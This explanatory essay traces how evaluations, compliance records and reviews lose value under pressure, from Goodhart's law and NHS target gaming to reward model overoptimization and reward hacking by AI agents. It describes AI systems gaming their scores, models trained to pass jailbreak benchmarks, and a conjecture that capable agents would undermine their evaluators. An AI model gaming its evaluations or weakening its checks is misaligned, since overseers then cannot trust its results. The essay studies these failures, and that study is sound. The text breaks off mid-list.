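# How safety evaluations, compliance processes and human oversight lose their value over time

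## What does it mean for a safety check to degrade?

A safety check is any test, record, gate or review whose result should inform a decision about safety, such as whether to open a plant, sell a car, give a patient a drug or release software. People rely on checks because they can rarely observe safety directly. An airline, for example, cannot observe whether it will have an accident next year. A check can be a good guide to these decisions for years and then become a poor one, even though its scores, signatures and certificates look the same or better. Economists, auditors, engineers and, more recently, AI researchers have described this pattern, usually under different names.

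Checks come in four broad kinds. An evaluation metric is a number that sums up performance on a test, such as a learner driver's score on the theory exam. A compliance record documents that someone did what a rule required, such as the sheet on a café fridge where staff write down the temperature twice a day. An approval gate is a point that someone or something may pass only if a stated condition is met, such as the height bar at a fairground ride. In a human review, a person judges a case, as when a second pharmacist reads a prescription before the patient gets the medicine. Most safety regimes combine these checks. For example, a project passes a gate by reaching a required score, a reviewer signs off, and someone records each step.

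All of them measure a proxy, something that stands in for what people care about but cannot measure directly. The theory exam uses answers to questions as a proxy for driving ability. The height bar uses height as a proxy for whether the restraint will hold a rider's body. The fridge sheet is two steps removed from its subject, since the ink stands in for the temperature and the temperature for the bacteria. The gap does little harm as long as the proxy and the real thing change together, but it becomes a problem when one changes without the other.

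### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The most quoted remark about proxies that stop tracking what they stand for began as a joke about monetary policy. In the late 1960s economists were arguing over whether the amount of money people want to hold follows incomes and interest rates closely enough for a central bank to base policy on it. The Bank of England assigned the question to Charles Goodhart, an economist on its staff. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the equations fitted past data well, and that the Bank used them as one argument for ending its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. The equation for broad money (which includes both interest-bearing and non-interest-bearing bank deposits) then broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the change of rules. Banks, now free to compete, bid so hard for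 deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it straight back, which would raise the measured amount of money without financing anything.

He was intrigued that the trouble followed a pattern. Between 1972 and 1974 such equations performed badly in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the measure that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

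Goodhart stated his law in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings the following year, lists that paper as the first to mention "Goodhart's Law". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original formulation as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...", then splits the idea into several formal variants. Goodhart called the law a "jocular footnote", and by 1997 he remembered a stronger version, in which the regularity "will collapse" rather than "will tend to collapse".

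According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate government programmes, seems to have been the first to describe this problem. Versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969, and the familiar one dates from 1976. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that the indicator also becomes more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

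In an experiment in Texarkana, contractors gave extra lessons in schools to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on the final test. As a result, the scores no longer measured what the children had learned, and the children had spent their lessons on a handful of test items.

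Campbell's other telling example is a comparison between two sets of numbers from Chicago. Elaborate precautions surrounded the voting figures and hardly any surrounded the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to. Votes had long decided jobs, money and power, so plenty of people had reason to corrupt them, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. (Campbell admitted that the evidence for the law was mostly anecdotal.)

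The best-known version came later still. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), said: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A target, here, is a measure on which rewards, penalties or permissions depend. Strathern was paraphrasing Keith Hoskin, who had extended Goodhart's remark to accountability in general a year earlier. The next sentence in Strathern's paper, quoted in the blog essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, is less famous but more exact: the more people come to expect good examination results, the poorer the examination becomes "as a discriminator of individual performances".

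These are three different claims. Goodhart's is about inference, because a statistical relationship may stop holding once somebody tries to use it for control. This can happen without anyone cheating, as with the borrowers who redeposited their loans, which was lawful and sensible. Campbell's is about how pressure on people can damage the work as well as the number. Strathern's leaves out the statistics and the hedge, and taken literally it means that every target is bad. Goodhart can hardly have meant that. The newsletter essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out that he advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting.

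Even the 1975 wording has a counterexample, from the economics writer Noah Smith, whom the blog essay also quotes. Populations that wash their hands more have less communicable disease, and this still holds after governments have pushed hand-washing by law and in schools. Presumably this is because washing hands removes germs, so getting people to wash more reduces disease. Ticking a hand-washing chart doesn't remove germs, and a rule that rewards ticks could easily produce more of them without cleaner hands. Goodhart's law therefore describes a tendency, and how strongly it applies to a given check depends on what connects the proxy to the hazard.

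### Three ways to lose probative value

A safety check degrades when it gets worse over time at separating safe cases from unsafe ones. To borrow a term from law, it loses probative value, which here means how far its result should change a reasonable person's belief about safety. If nearly all safe cars pass an inspection and nearly all dangerous ones fail, a pass is strong evidence that a car is safe. If every car passes, a pass is no evidence of safety, however thorough the inspection looks. A check can therefore degrade even while staff still carry it out and its results look good.

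Take the café fridge again. The sheet on its door can fail in several quite different ways.

Suppose the café buys a second fridge for the cellar and starts keeping cooked rice in it. Staff still log only the old fridge, honestly and accurately, at four degrees. This is *rigid* degradation, in which the check stays fixed while the hazard changes. Manheim lists it among the main ways that metrics fail: a measure stays in use after the conditions that made it useful have gone.

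Now suppose there is only the one fridge, but the owner starts docking pay for gaps in the sheet. Soon someone is filling in the whole week on Friday afternoon, and the record is more complete than ever. This is *gamed* degradation, in which results improve but the thing they are supposed to measure does not. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts a famous industrial case in which Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's behaviour during the test.

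The people who set a target can also have a motive to let the figures be manipulated. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account attributed to Goodhart on a central-banking blog, points out that authorities often want to show they have met their own targets, so they may not intervene when they notice manipulation. Similarly, a café owner who wants to pass a hygiene inspection has little reason to ask why every entry in the records is in the same pen.

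The last possibility is that staff honestly write down nine degrees every day, but nobody reads the sheet or throws out any food. This is *decorative* degradation, in which nobody's decision depends on the result. Manheim gives an office example in which a company bases promotions on metrics in theory, but managers apply them selectively, so the numbers are "window dressing" for choices made on other grounds. Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, suspects something related in university audits, which appear to test how well academics perform but, as everyone involved knows, really test how amenable they are to auditing.

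The decorative form fits the definition a little awkwardly, because the thermometer may be working perfectly and anyone who read the sheet would learn something. But most people who rely on a check never see the reading. They see that the café has a food safety procedure and is open, or that a product went through review and is on sale. If the café would have been open and the product on sale whatever the result, those facts carry no information about safety. Safety researchers call it "probative blindness" when an organisation draws confidence from such activity without learning anything from it.

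All three differ from a check that never worked. If the café's thermometer has been stuck at four degrees since it came out of the box, the sheet has not degraded, because it never had any value as evidence. Manheim's example from nutrition is total fat intake. It was easy to understand, and for a time people widely believed that dietary fat was bad, but the total combines trans fats, which do harm, with polyunsaturated fats, which seem to do good. Total fat was a poor measure from the start, and did not become one through gaming or a change in the human body.

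The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A gamed check may recover if the owner stops docking pay, and a rigid one may recover if someone adds the second fridge to the sheet. A decorative check needs a person with the authority to throw food away. None of these remedies fixes a stuck thermometer. To tell a degraded check from one that never worked, someone needs evidence from the check's early days that good results went with safe cases. A long, steady record of passes isn't enough, because a stuck thermometer can produce one too.

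Real cases also mix the forms. *Issues in Science and Technology* describes how a fixed benchmark for "jailbreak resistance" (how well an AI model withstands prompts designed to get round its safeguards) goes stale in two ways. Developers train their models to pass that particular test, which is gaming or something close to it, and attackers invent methods that the test does not contain, which makes it rigid. The magazine calls such decay inevitable, but the hand-washing example is a reason to prefer Goodhart's weaker "tend to". It also advises overseers to ask regularly whether they "can still trust what the evaluation is measuring", as well as what the latest result was, and this advice holds even if decay is not inevitable.

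### How a record can improve while the check fails

A small calculation shows why good results are poor evidence that a check still works. Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 systems, of which 800 are safe and 200 are unsafe. The test passes 95% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones.

So 760 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones pass, which is a pass rate of 78%. Of the 780 that pass, 2.6% are unsafe, compared with 20% of all the systems. Picking only from systems that passed therefore cuts the risk of getting an unsafe one to about an eighth.

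Some years later the mix of systems is the same, but 80% of the unsafe ones now pass. Perhaps their makers have learned what the inspector looks for, or perhaps the systems are unsafe in new ways that the test does not cover. As before, 760 safe systems pass, but now 160 unsafe ones do too, which raises the pass rate to 92%. Of the 920 systems that passed, 17.4% are unsafe, only slightly less than the 20% among all systems tested.

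A safety check loses probative value as the pass rate of unsafe systems approaches that of safe ones. Before any test, the odds that a system is safe are 4 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by the pass rate of safe systems divided by the pass rate of unsafe ones. At first, 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones pass, so the multiplier is 9.5 and a pass raises the odds to 38 to 1. Later, 80% of unsafe systems pass, so the multiplier is about 1.2 and a pass raises the odds only to 4.75 to 1. If the multiplier were 1, a pass would carry no information.

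| Situation | Unsafe systems that pass | Overall pass rate | Unsafe share of passed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working check | 10% | 78% | 2.6% |
| Degraded check | 80% | 92% | 17.4% |
| Check that never worked | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Working check, systems really are safer (3.5% unsafe) | 10% | 92% | 0.4% |

The number of unsafe systems with a certificate has risen from 20 to 160, but a manager who sees only the pass rate sees a rise of 14 points and may well conclude that the systems have improved. Confidence in safety that exceeds what the checks have shown is usually called false assurance.

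The degradation is hard to see from the test's failures alone. The degraded test still fails 40 unsafe systems, and half of the systems it fails are unsafe, compared with a fifth of systems overall. Anyone who asks whether the test still catches unsafe systems will truthfully be told that it does, with examples. But people act on the passes, and a pass is now almost no evidence that a system is safe.

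These figures don't change when a check becomes decorative. If the test remains as accurate as it was in the first year but systems that fail it go into service anyway, the pass rate is still 78% and the unsafe share of passed systems is still 2.6%, even though all 200 unsafe systems are in use.

In the last row of the table, the test has not changed, but the makers have improved their systems so that only 3.5% are unsafe instead of 20%. The pass rate is again 92%, the same as for the organisation that certified 160 unsafe systems. The proportion of unsafe systems that pass would distinguish the two cases, but nobody can calculate it from a record of passes and failures without some independent way of learning which systems were unsafe.

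## Why does a measure weaken when decisions depend on it?

A test like the one above may start to pass more unsafe systems because makers learn what the inspector looks for, but this is only one reason. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. They imagine a regulator, meaning anyone who uses numbers to make choices. The regulator has a goal but can see only a metric, so it keeps whatever scores above a threshold.

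### Luck, extremes, causes and opponents

In *regressional* Goodhart, a measure misleads mostly because of luck. Suppose a railway hires the track contractor that had the fewest accidents last year. That contractor is probably careful, but it was probably also lucky, so its record will likely get worse even if it works exactly as before. Any inexact measure mixes the goal with noise, so choosing the top scores selects partly for noise, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the team will be worse than someone would expect if they assumed that ability rises in step with height.

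*Extremal* Goodhart happens when pursuing high scores leads beyond the range in which the link between the measure and the goal has been observed. Suppose that, among ordinary smoke alarms, the more sensitive ones save more lives. If a landlord then installs the most sensitive alarm ever made, it will go off whenever someone makes toast, and the tenants will take the battery out. The link can fail because the rule was always too simple and only happened to fit ordinary cases, or because the world works differently at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit, so a crane driver who trusts such a gauge gets the most misleading reading in the worst weather.

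In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Suppose that factories whose staff report many near misses have fewer serious accidents, because managers who listen to their staff get both more reports and safer machines. Head office sees the correlation and sets a quota of ten reports a month. Staff meet the quota, but managers listen no more than before, so the machines are no safer. Demski and Garrabrant's example is someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. The intervention can also spoil a relationship that everyone had understood correctly. A developer may read a wind map accurately, but covering the windiest hills with windmills slows the wind that the map recorded.

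*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second party with its own aims, such as the Volkswagen engineers whose software recognised the emissions test. The regulator can also create the opponent. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, workers paid for each hazard they find and remove on a building site could start leaving hazards lying about.

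In the forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, one reader of the fourfold scheme objected that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be something the original law was about. The objection to "regressional" seems right for safety checks. If luck makes up the same share of contractors' records every year, those records are as good a guide in the tenth year as in the first, and the railway's mistake was to expect too much of the top score. It can correct for this by adjusting extreme scores towards the average, if it knows roughly how noisy they are.

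The other three mechanisms are harder to correct, partly because they can stay hidden. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. An opponent has a particular reason to wait, since manipulating the measure during a trial period would reveal the plan. So a pilot in which little depends on the measure can go well and still provide little evidence of how the measure will perform once careers or contracts depend on it.

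### Why the tails of the error matter

How much does hard selection cost? The simplest model splits the metric into two parts, M = G + error, where G is the goal. For the railway, M is a contractor's safety record and G is how safe its work really is. Suppose first that G and the error both follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, each with an average of zero, and that they are independent, meaning that good and bad contractors are equally prone to lucky or unlucky records. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the standard formula for the goal that a score of m leads one to expect:

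expected G = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If the goal and the error have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A contractor with a record of 2 then has an expected safety of 1, and one with a record of 4 has an expected safety of 2. If the railway requires a record of 4 instead of 2, the expected gap between record and safety grows from 1 to 2, but the contractor it gets is still safer on average.

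The metric does become less able to rank the contractors who clear the bar. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between M and G among the top scorers only. When errors are normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. The best few records are nearly the same, and the small differences between them are mostly luck.

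A very high score is weaker evidence of a high G when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a normal curve. Suppose clerks type the records by hand and occasionally misplace a decimal point, so that a contractor's score comes out ten or a hundred times too high. A moderately good record still suggests a good contractor, but the best record in the country is almost certainly a typing mistake and therefore almost no evidence of the quality of the contractor's work. When errors are normal, a very high total most likely comes from a good G and a fairly large error, whereas with heavy-tailed errors it most likely comes from an ordinary G and one enormous error.

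El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through several cases in which the goal can only lie between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential curve, which thins out faster than a heavy tail but more slowly than a normal one, the goal rises with stricter selection and then levels off. They call this weak Goodhart, in which further selection is useless. If the error follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed form, the goal rises, then falls sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. They call this strong Goodhart, in which further selection does harm. This happens because a poor contractor needs a bigger error than a good one to reach the same bar, and under a power law bigger errors overshoot by more. Among the records that clear the bar, the highest therefore tend to belong to the worse contractors.

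Under their rule of thumb for such errors, choosing any group smaller than roughly the top half can be counterproductive even when the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their corresponding formula for normally distributed errors would allow a much narrower selection, about one in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

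A metric can remain useful if the goal itself has a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the goal and the metric's error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between goal and metric among the top scorers approaches 1. For example, if factories' true emissions differ by a factor of a thousand and the sensors are rarely off by more than a fifth, the factory with the highest reading is very probably among the worst polluters.

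All of this assumes that the error is independent of the goal. If it is, a safer contractor is always at least as likely to clear a given bar as a more dangerous one, so choosing among those who clear it may be useless but can't be worse on average than choosing at random. Selection can be worse than random when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the tail of the error is heaviest where the goal is worst, and stricter selection then drives the expected goal down without limit. Something similar could happen if the worst-run contractors also keep the most chaotic records, because the most flattering record would then tend to come from one of them.

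Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption more generally. When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selection keeps raising the goal however the two are correlated, even though the correlation among the top scorers still goes to zero. They call this benign Goodhart. They also give an example in which selection drives the goal to its minimum, because the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is small. In that example, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so tail weight alone doesn't determine the danger.

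Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that selecting for higher scores will keep improving the true goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a simple counterexample in which the measurement is perfect for very good and very bad cases but has wide, normally distributed errors for cases within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these middling cases when their errors are large and positive. As a result, the expected value of the goal never rises more than one standard deviation above the average, however high the required score.

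Gao and colleagues measured this effect in AI training. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, or proxies, to imitate it, and then selected or trained for answers that the proxies scored highly. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the later decline was gentler.

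Independent normal noise can't produce such a peak, since the formula above only rises. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers are better within the training data, the imitator learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. One test was ambiguous, but overall the scores looked light-tailed, so they think dependence between the error and the goal is the more likely cause of the decline. They didn't test the reward models Gao and colleagues used, so heavy tails could still explain the decline in those models.

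### The work that nobody measures

The model so far covers choosing among contractors whose work stays the same. But people who know what an evaluator measures can also change what they do. Economists had a theory of this well before AI researchers took an interest.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Earlier theory could not account for the opponents' worry because it treated work as a single task. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker has several tasks that compete for attention, and the employer can measure only some of them.

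Their central result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The builder is willing to put in a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided. If the owner offers even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all of that work into punctuality, because nothing else earns extra. The best contract therefore pays a fixed price with no bonus. This holds even if the builder is indifferent to financial risk, so the result doesn't depend on the usual reason for avoiding bonuses, which is that they make pay unpredictable.

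The conclusion depends on the tasks competing for time or attention. If work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a larger bonus. Suppose mechanics have to open an engine to carry out a measured check, and can then see a worn hose that isn't on any checklist. Rewarding the check probably gets more hoses replaced. If instead the check takes the hour they would have spent walking round the aircraft looking for anything odd, rewarding it means they notice fewer problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest without strong incentives.

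### The same result for AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and code. Reward hacking is their name for what such an agent does when it scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
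- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.
- When the agent has several tools, the number of dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

They then assume that the agent acts as if it gave each quality an effective weight. Each quality has a true worth, w, and the evaluation attaches a reward, r, to each quality it measures. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the score, rather than the designers' real aim, drives the agent. The effective weight of a measured quality is λr + (1 − λ)w. An unmeasured quality earns no reward, so its effective weight is only (1 − λ)w.

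Under their Proposition 1, which requires only the first four axioms, no unmeasured quality gets more effort than it would under the ideal division, and it gets strictly less if it receives some effort in both cases. The total value of the work is also strictly below the best attainable. The proof uses the fact that unmeasured qualities have the lowest effective weight relative to their worth, so effort shifts from them to the others.

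Suppose two qualities matter equally, such as the speed and security of an agent's code, but the evaluation measures only speed. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so extra effort adds less and less, and the total effort is 1. Spending half on each is ideal, which makes each quality 0.71 and the total value 1.41. If r and w are 1 and λ is 0.8, the effective weights are 1 for speed and 0.2 for security. The agent's best strategy under these weights is to divide its effort in proportion to their squares, spending 0.96 on speed and 0.04 on security. Measured quality then rises from 0.71 to 0.98, while total value falls from 1.41 to 1.18.

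Other values of λ show how the damage depends on the pull of the score:

| Pull of the score (λ) | Effort on security | Speed (measured) | Security (unmeasured) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

At λ = 0.2 the total has fallen by less than 1%, while the measured score has risen by 10%. Proposition 1 also holds in that row. It shows that some loss is inevitable, but not whether the loss is large enough to worry about.

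Wang and Huang's Proposition 2 concerns tools. Each tool brings at least one quality of its own (does the agent use it correctly?), and each pair of tools that interact brings another (does the output of one suit the other?). If every pair interacts, ten tools give 55 qualities and a hundred give 5,050. An evaluation team that can handle five qualities per tool covers 50 of the 55, which is 91%, and later 500 of the 5,050, which is 10%. In general, coverage shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit as tools multiply. They propose an experiment in which researchers give the same model more and more tools and track the qualities that nobody scores, but they report no results. (They also conjecture that a capable enough agent would start to weaken its evaluators.)

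### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

Most of Wang and Huang's axioms seem hard to deny, but their formula for the weights makes a stronger assumption. It assumes that, to the extent an agent isn't following the score, it wants exactly what its designers want. With no evaluation at all (λ = 0), the agent therefore does ideal work. Real workers and AI systems may have other inclinations, including doing very little. Measuring speed could then improve on what they would have done without it, even if security still suffers. The proposition compares a measured agent with a perfect one, so it doesn't show that measurement makes things worse.

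The result also depends on the fixed budget of effort. If the target made the agent in the example spend 44% more effort in total, divided in the same lopsided way, total value would return to 1.41. Holmstrom and Milgrom let total effort vary for this reason. But security would still be only 0.24, a third of its ideal level. Adding the two qualities together can therefore understate the loss, because it assumes that speed can make up for poor security, which is often untrue in safety. If value were the product of the two qualities instead of their sum, the original shift of effort would cut it by 62% rather than 17%.

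Another assumption is that the evaluation measures some qualities and misses others entirely. Wang and Huang consider the objection that a single overall score could cover everything. They answer that a single number is just one dimension of feedback and leaves nearly all of the agent's behaviour uncontrolled. But in their own model, the agent in the example divides its effort equally if it is rewarded on the sum of speed and security, a single number. Control depends on whether the scoring responds to every quality in the right proportion, not on how many scores there are. Building such a score is very hard, and probably impossible for most work.

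Wang and Huang also propose dividing a quality's effective weight by its true worth to get an index that predicts distortion before an agent is deployed. They state that, if all qualities respond to effort in the same way, a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. The example contradicts this. When the reward for speed is halved, speed's index drops to 0.6, yet the agent still spends 90% of its effort on speed instead of the ideal 50%, because the index for security is even lower, at 0.2. The cut-off at 1 is therefore uninformative here, although the ranking of qualities is still useful.

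Proposition 2 has a larger gap. Its counting is sound if a fixed share of all pairs of tools interact. If each new tool interacts with only, say, ten others, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools, and a budget that grows at the same rate can keep up. But thinner coverage doesn't necessarily lead to worse behaviour. Suppose the example has a great many equally important qualities, with effective weights still at 1 for those the evaluation covers and 0.2 for the rest. The agent loses 17% of the attainable value when half of the qualities are covered and 24% when a tenth are, but only 7% when a hundredth are, because so few qualities, each worth so little extra, can take hardly any effort away from the rest.

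The loss keeps growing if the same total reward falls on fewer qualities, reaching 22% when the reward covers half of them, 62% when it covers a tenth and 88% when it covers a hundredth. This may be the realistic case, since developers may well train an agent with hundreds of tools on a handful of pass-or-fail tests. But the conclusion that more tools mean worse hacking depends on this extra assumption.

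### When the law does not bite

A measure stays useful as a target when the pressure on it is weak, when its errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the goal, or when it captures nearly all of the goal. People who run checks can sometimes create these conditions.

Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilisation, a way to keep optimisation pressure weak. One picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f of a set of options that is trustworthy on the whole, rather than taking the option with the highest score. If the average error across the set is at most c, the expected overestimate for the chosen option is at most c/f. With an average error of 0.1 points, that limit is 1 point when picking from the top tenth and 10 points when picking from the top hundredth. The method requires somebody to know c and vouch for the set. Someone who keeps lowering f will also see the scores improve right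 up to the point where the choice goes wrong.

It can also be hard to tell when the pressure on a measure is weak. AI developers often penalise a model in training for straying too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can stay as close to that behaviour as one likes and still earn an enormous reward without any real improvement. It can do this by occasionally producing an answer with an extremely high score.

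One can also cap the score, which removes the heavy tail. But Kwa and colleagues point out that if real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, a capped score gives no reason to care about the largest ones. A safety index that caps every accident at ten points has the same defect, since it treats an explosion that destroys the plant like a bad fall from a ladder.

The most dependable protection is a measure that covers nearly the whole goal, but this is usually the least available option. Wang and Huang mention formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, as a case in which evaluation could cover every dimension. Even then, someone has to write a specification that includes everything important.

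Some researchers doubt that anyone can count on these conditions for general-purpose AI. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, because the favourable cases need narrow conditions. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they want a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. Their claim about the default is more a judgement than a result. The theorems show what follows from each kind of error. The few reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, though errors that depend on the goal could still make the measure fail.

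The claim about the breaking point has more support. Gao and colleagues could predict roughly where the gold score would peak, but they did so by fitting curves to the gold score itself. A railway or an AI developer that has only the metric can't do this, and in the experiment the metric kept rising after the gold score had peaked.

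## How do organisations game safety and performance targets?

From 2001 to 2005, the British government made the careers of English hospital managers depend on a few published performance figures. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar tax-funded health services without this pressure, so researchers could compare the results. England's figures improved a great deal, but inspectors found that staff had falsified some of them, and economists later tried to work out how much of the improvement was real.

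### England's star ratings

Each National Health Service trust, an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services, received a yearly rating of zero to three stars. A few key targets counted for most of the rating, and for hospitals most of these concerned waiting times. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central oversight, while those with none faced hostile headlines. In the first year, six of the twelve chief executives whose hospitals got no stars lost their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it to the production targets of Soviet industry.

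The reported gains were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. By spring 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were attending. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting over a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

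England's ambulance services improved too. Their main target was to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three of England's 32 services met this target in the year before star ratings, and 26 of 31 met it four years later. Wales had the same target without star ratings and stayed below 60%. Its government responded by lowering the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed both.

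The improvement was also very selective. The ratings set no eight-minute target for less urgent calls. At the start and again four years later, only one English service reached 75% of those calls within eight minutes.

### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Bevan and Hood take three kinds of gaming from studies of the Soviet economy. The first, the *ratchet effect*, arises when planners base next year's target on this year's result. A factory manager who beats the target by a wide margin will face a much harder one next year, so managers have a reason to hold back. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". The reported figures are accurate, but they understate what the factory could do.

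A *threshold effect* arises when organisations are judged only on whether they meet a target, not by how much. An A&E department that misses the four-hour limit has a strong reason to speed up, but one that usually finishes in two hours loses nothing by slowing to three hours and fifty minutes. Some English ambulance services allegedly moved vehicles from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more calls within eight minutes. That would help a service meet its target of 75% of calls, but people in remote villages would wait longer.

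It is hard to fix both problems at once. If every hospital has the same fixed target, the good ones can let their performance fall towards it. If each hospital's target depends on its own past results, hospitals no longer benefit from letting performance fall, but they don't benefit from a big improvement either.

*Output distortion* means meeting the target at the expense of something nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this, as with the builder who finishes on time but neglects the details. In the worst English example, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and that is probably an undercount.

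Some A&E departments met their targets by drafting in extra staff and cancelling operations while the government was measuring performance. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for new emergencies. Emergency patients also had to get a hospital bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals met this rule by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

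Ambulance staff sometimes altered response times to meet the eight-minute target. Inspectors found this by plotting how many responses took each length of time. In an accurate record, the number falls unevenly as times get longer, with no sudden drop at eight minutes. Some services recorded many responses at or just under eight minutes and suspiciously few just over it. The inspectors fitted a line to the counts between seven and eight minutes, used it to predict the count between eight and nine, and compared the prediction with the actual count. In about a third of services, staff had "corrected" response times by hand.

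A spike doesn't always mean cheating. One service had spikes at every whole minute because staff entered many of the times by hand and rounded them.

Bevan and Hamblin report that even the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20%. So most of the gain in the recorded times can't have come from these corrections. They are more worried about which calls were classed as life-threatening. The share of emergency calls put in that category ranged from under 10% at some services to over 50% at others. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues chose the category to suit the response time, although inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Choosing categories this way would leave no spike at eight minutes, so the inspectors' method could not have revealed how common it was.

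### What "target met" can mean

Suppose a hospital reports that it has met the four-hour A&E target. Bevan and Hood distinguish four situations that would produce the same report:

- The department deals with patients within four hours, and the rest of the hospital works as well as it should.
- The department deals with patients within four hours, but only because the hospital has cancelled operations to free up staff.
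- The recorded times are under four hours, but patients first sat outside in ambulances, so the target has lost its point.
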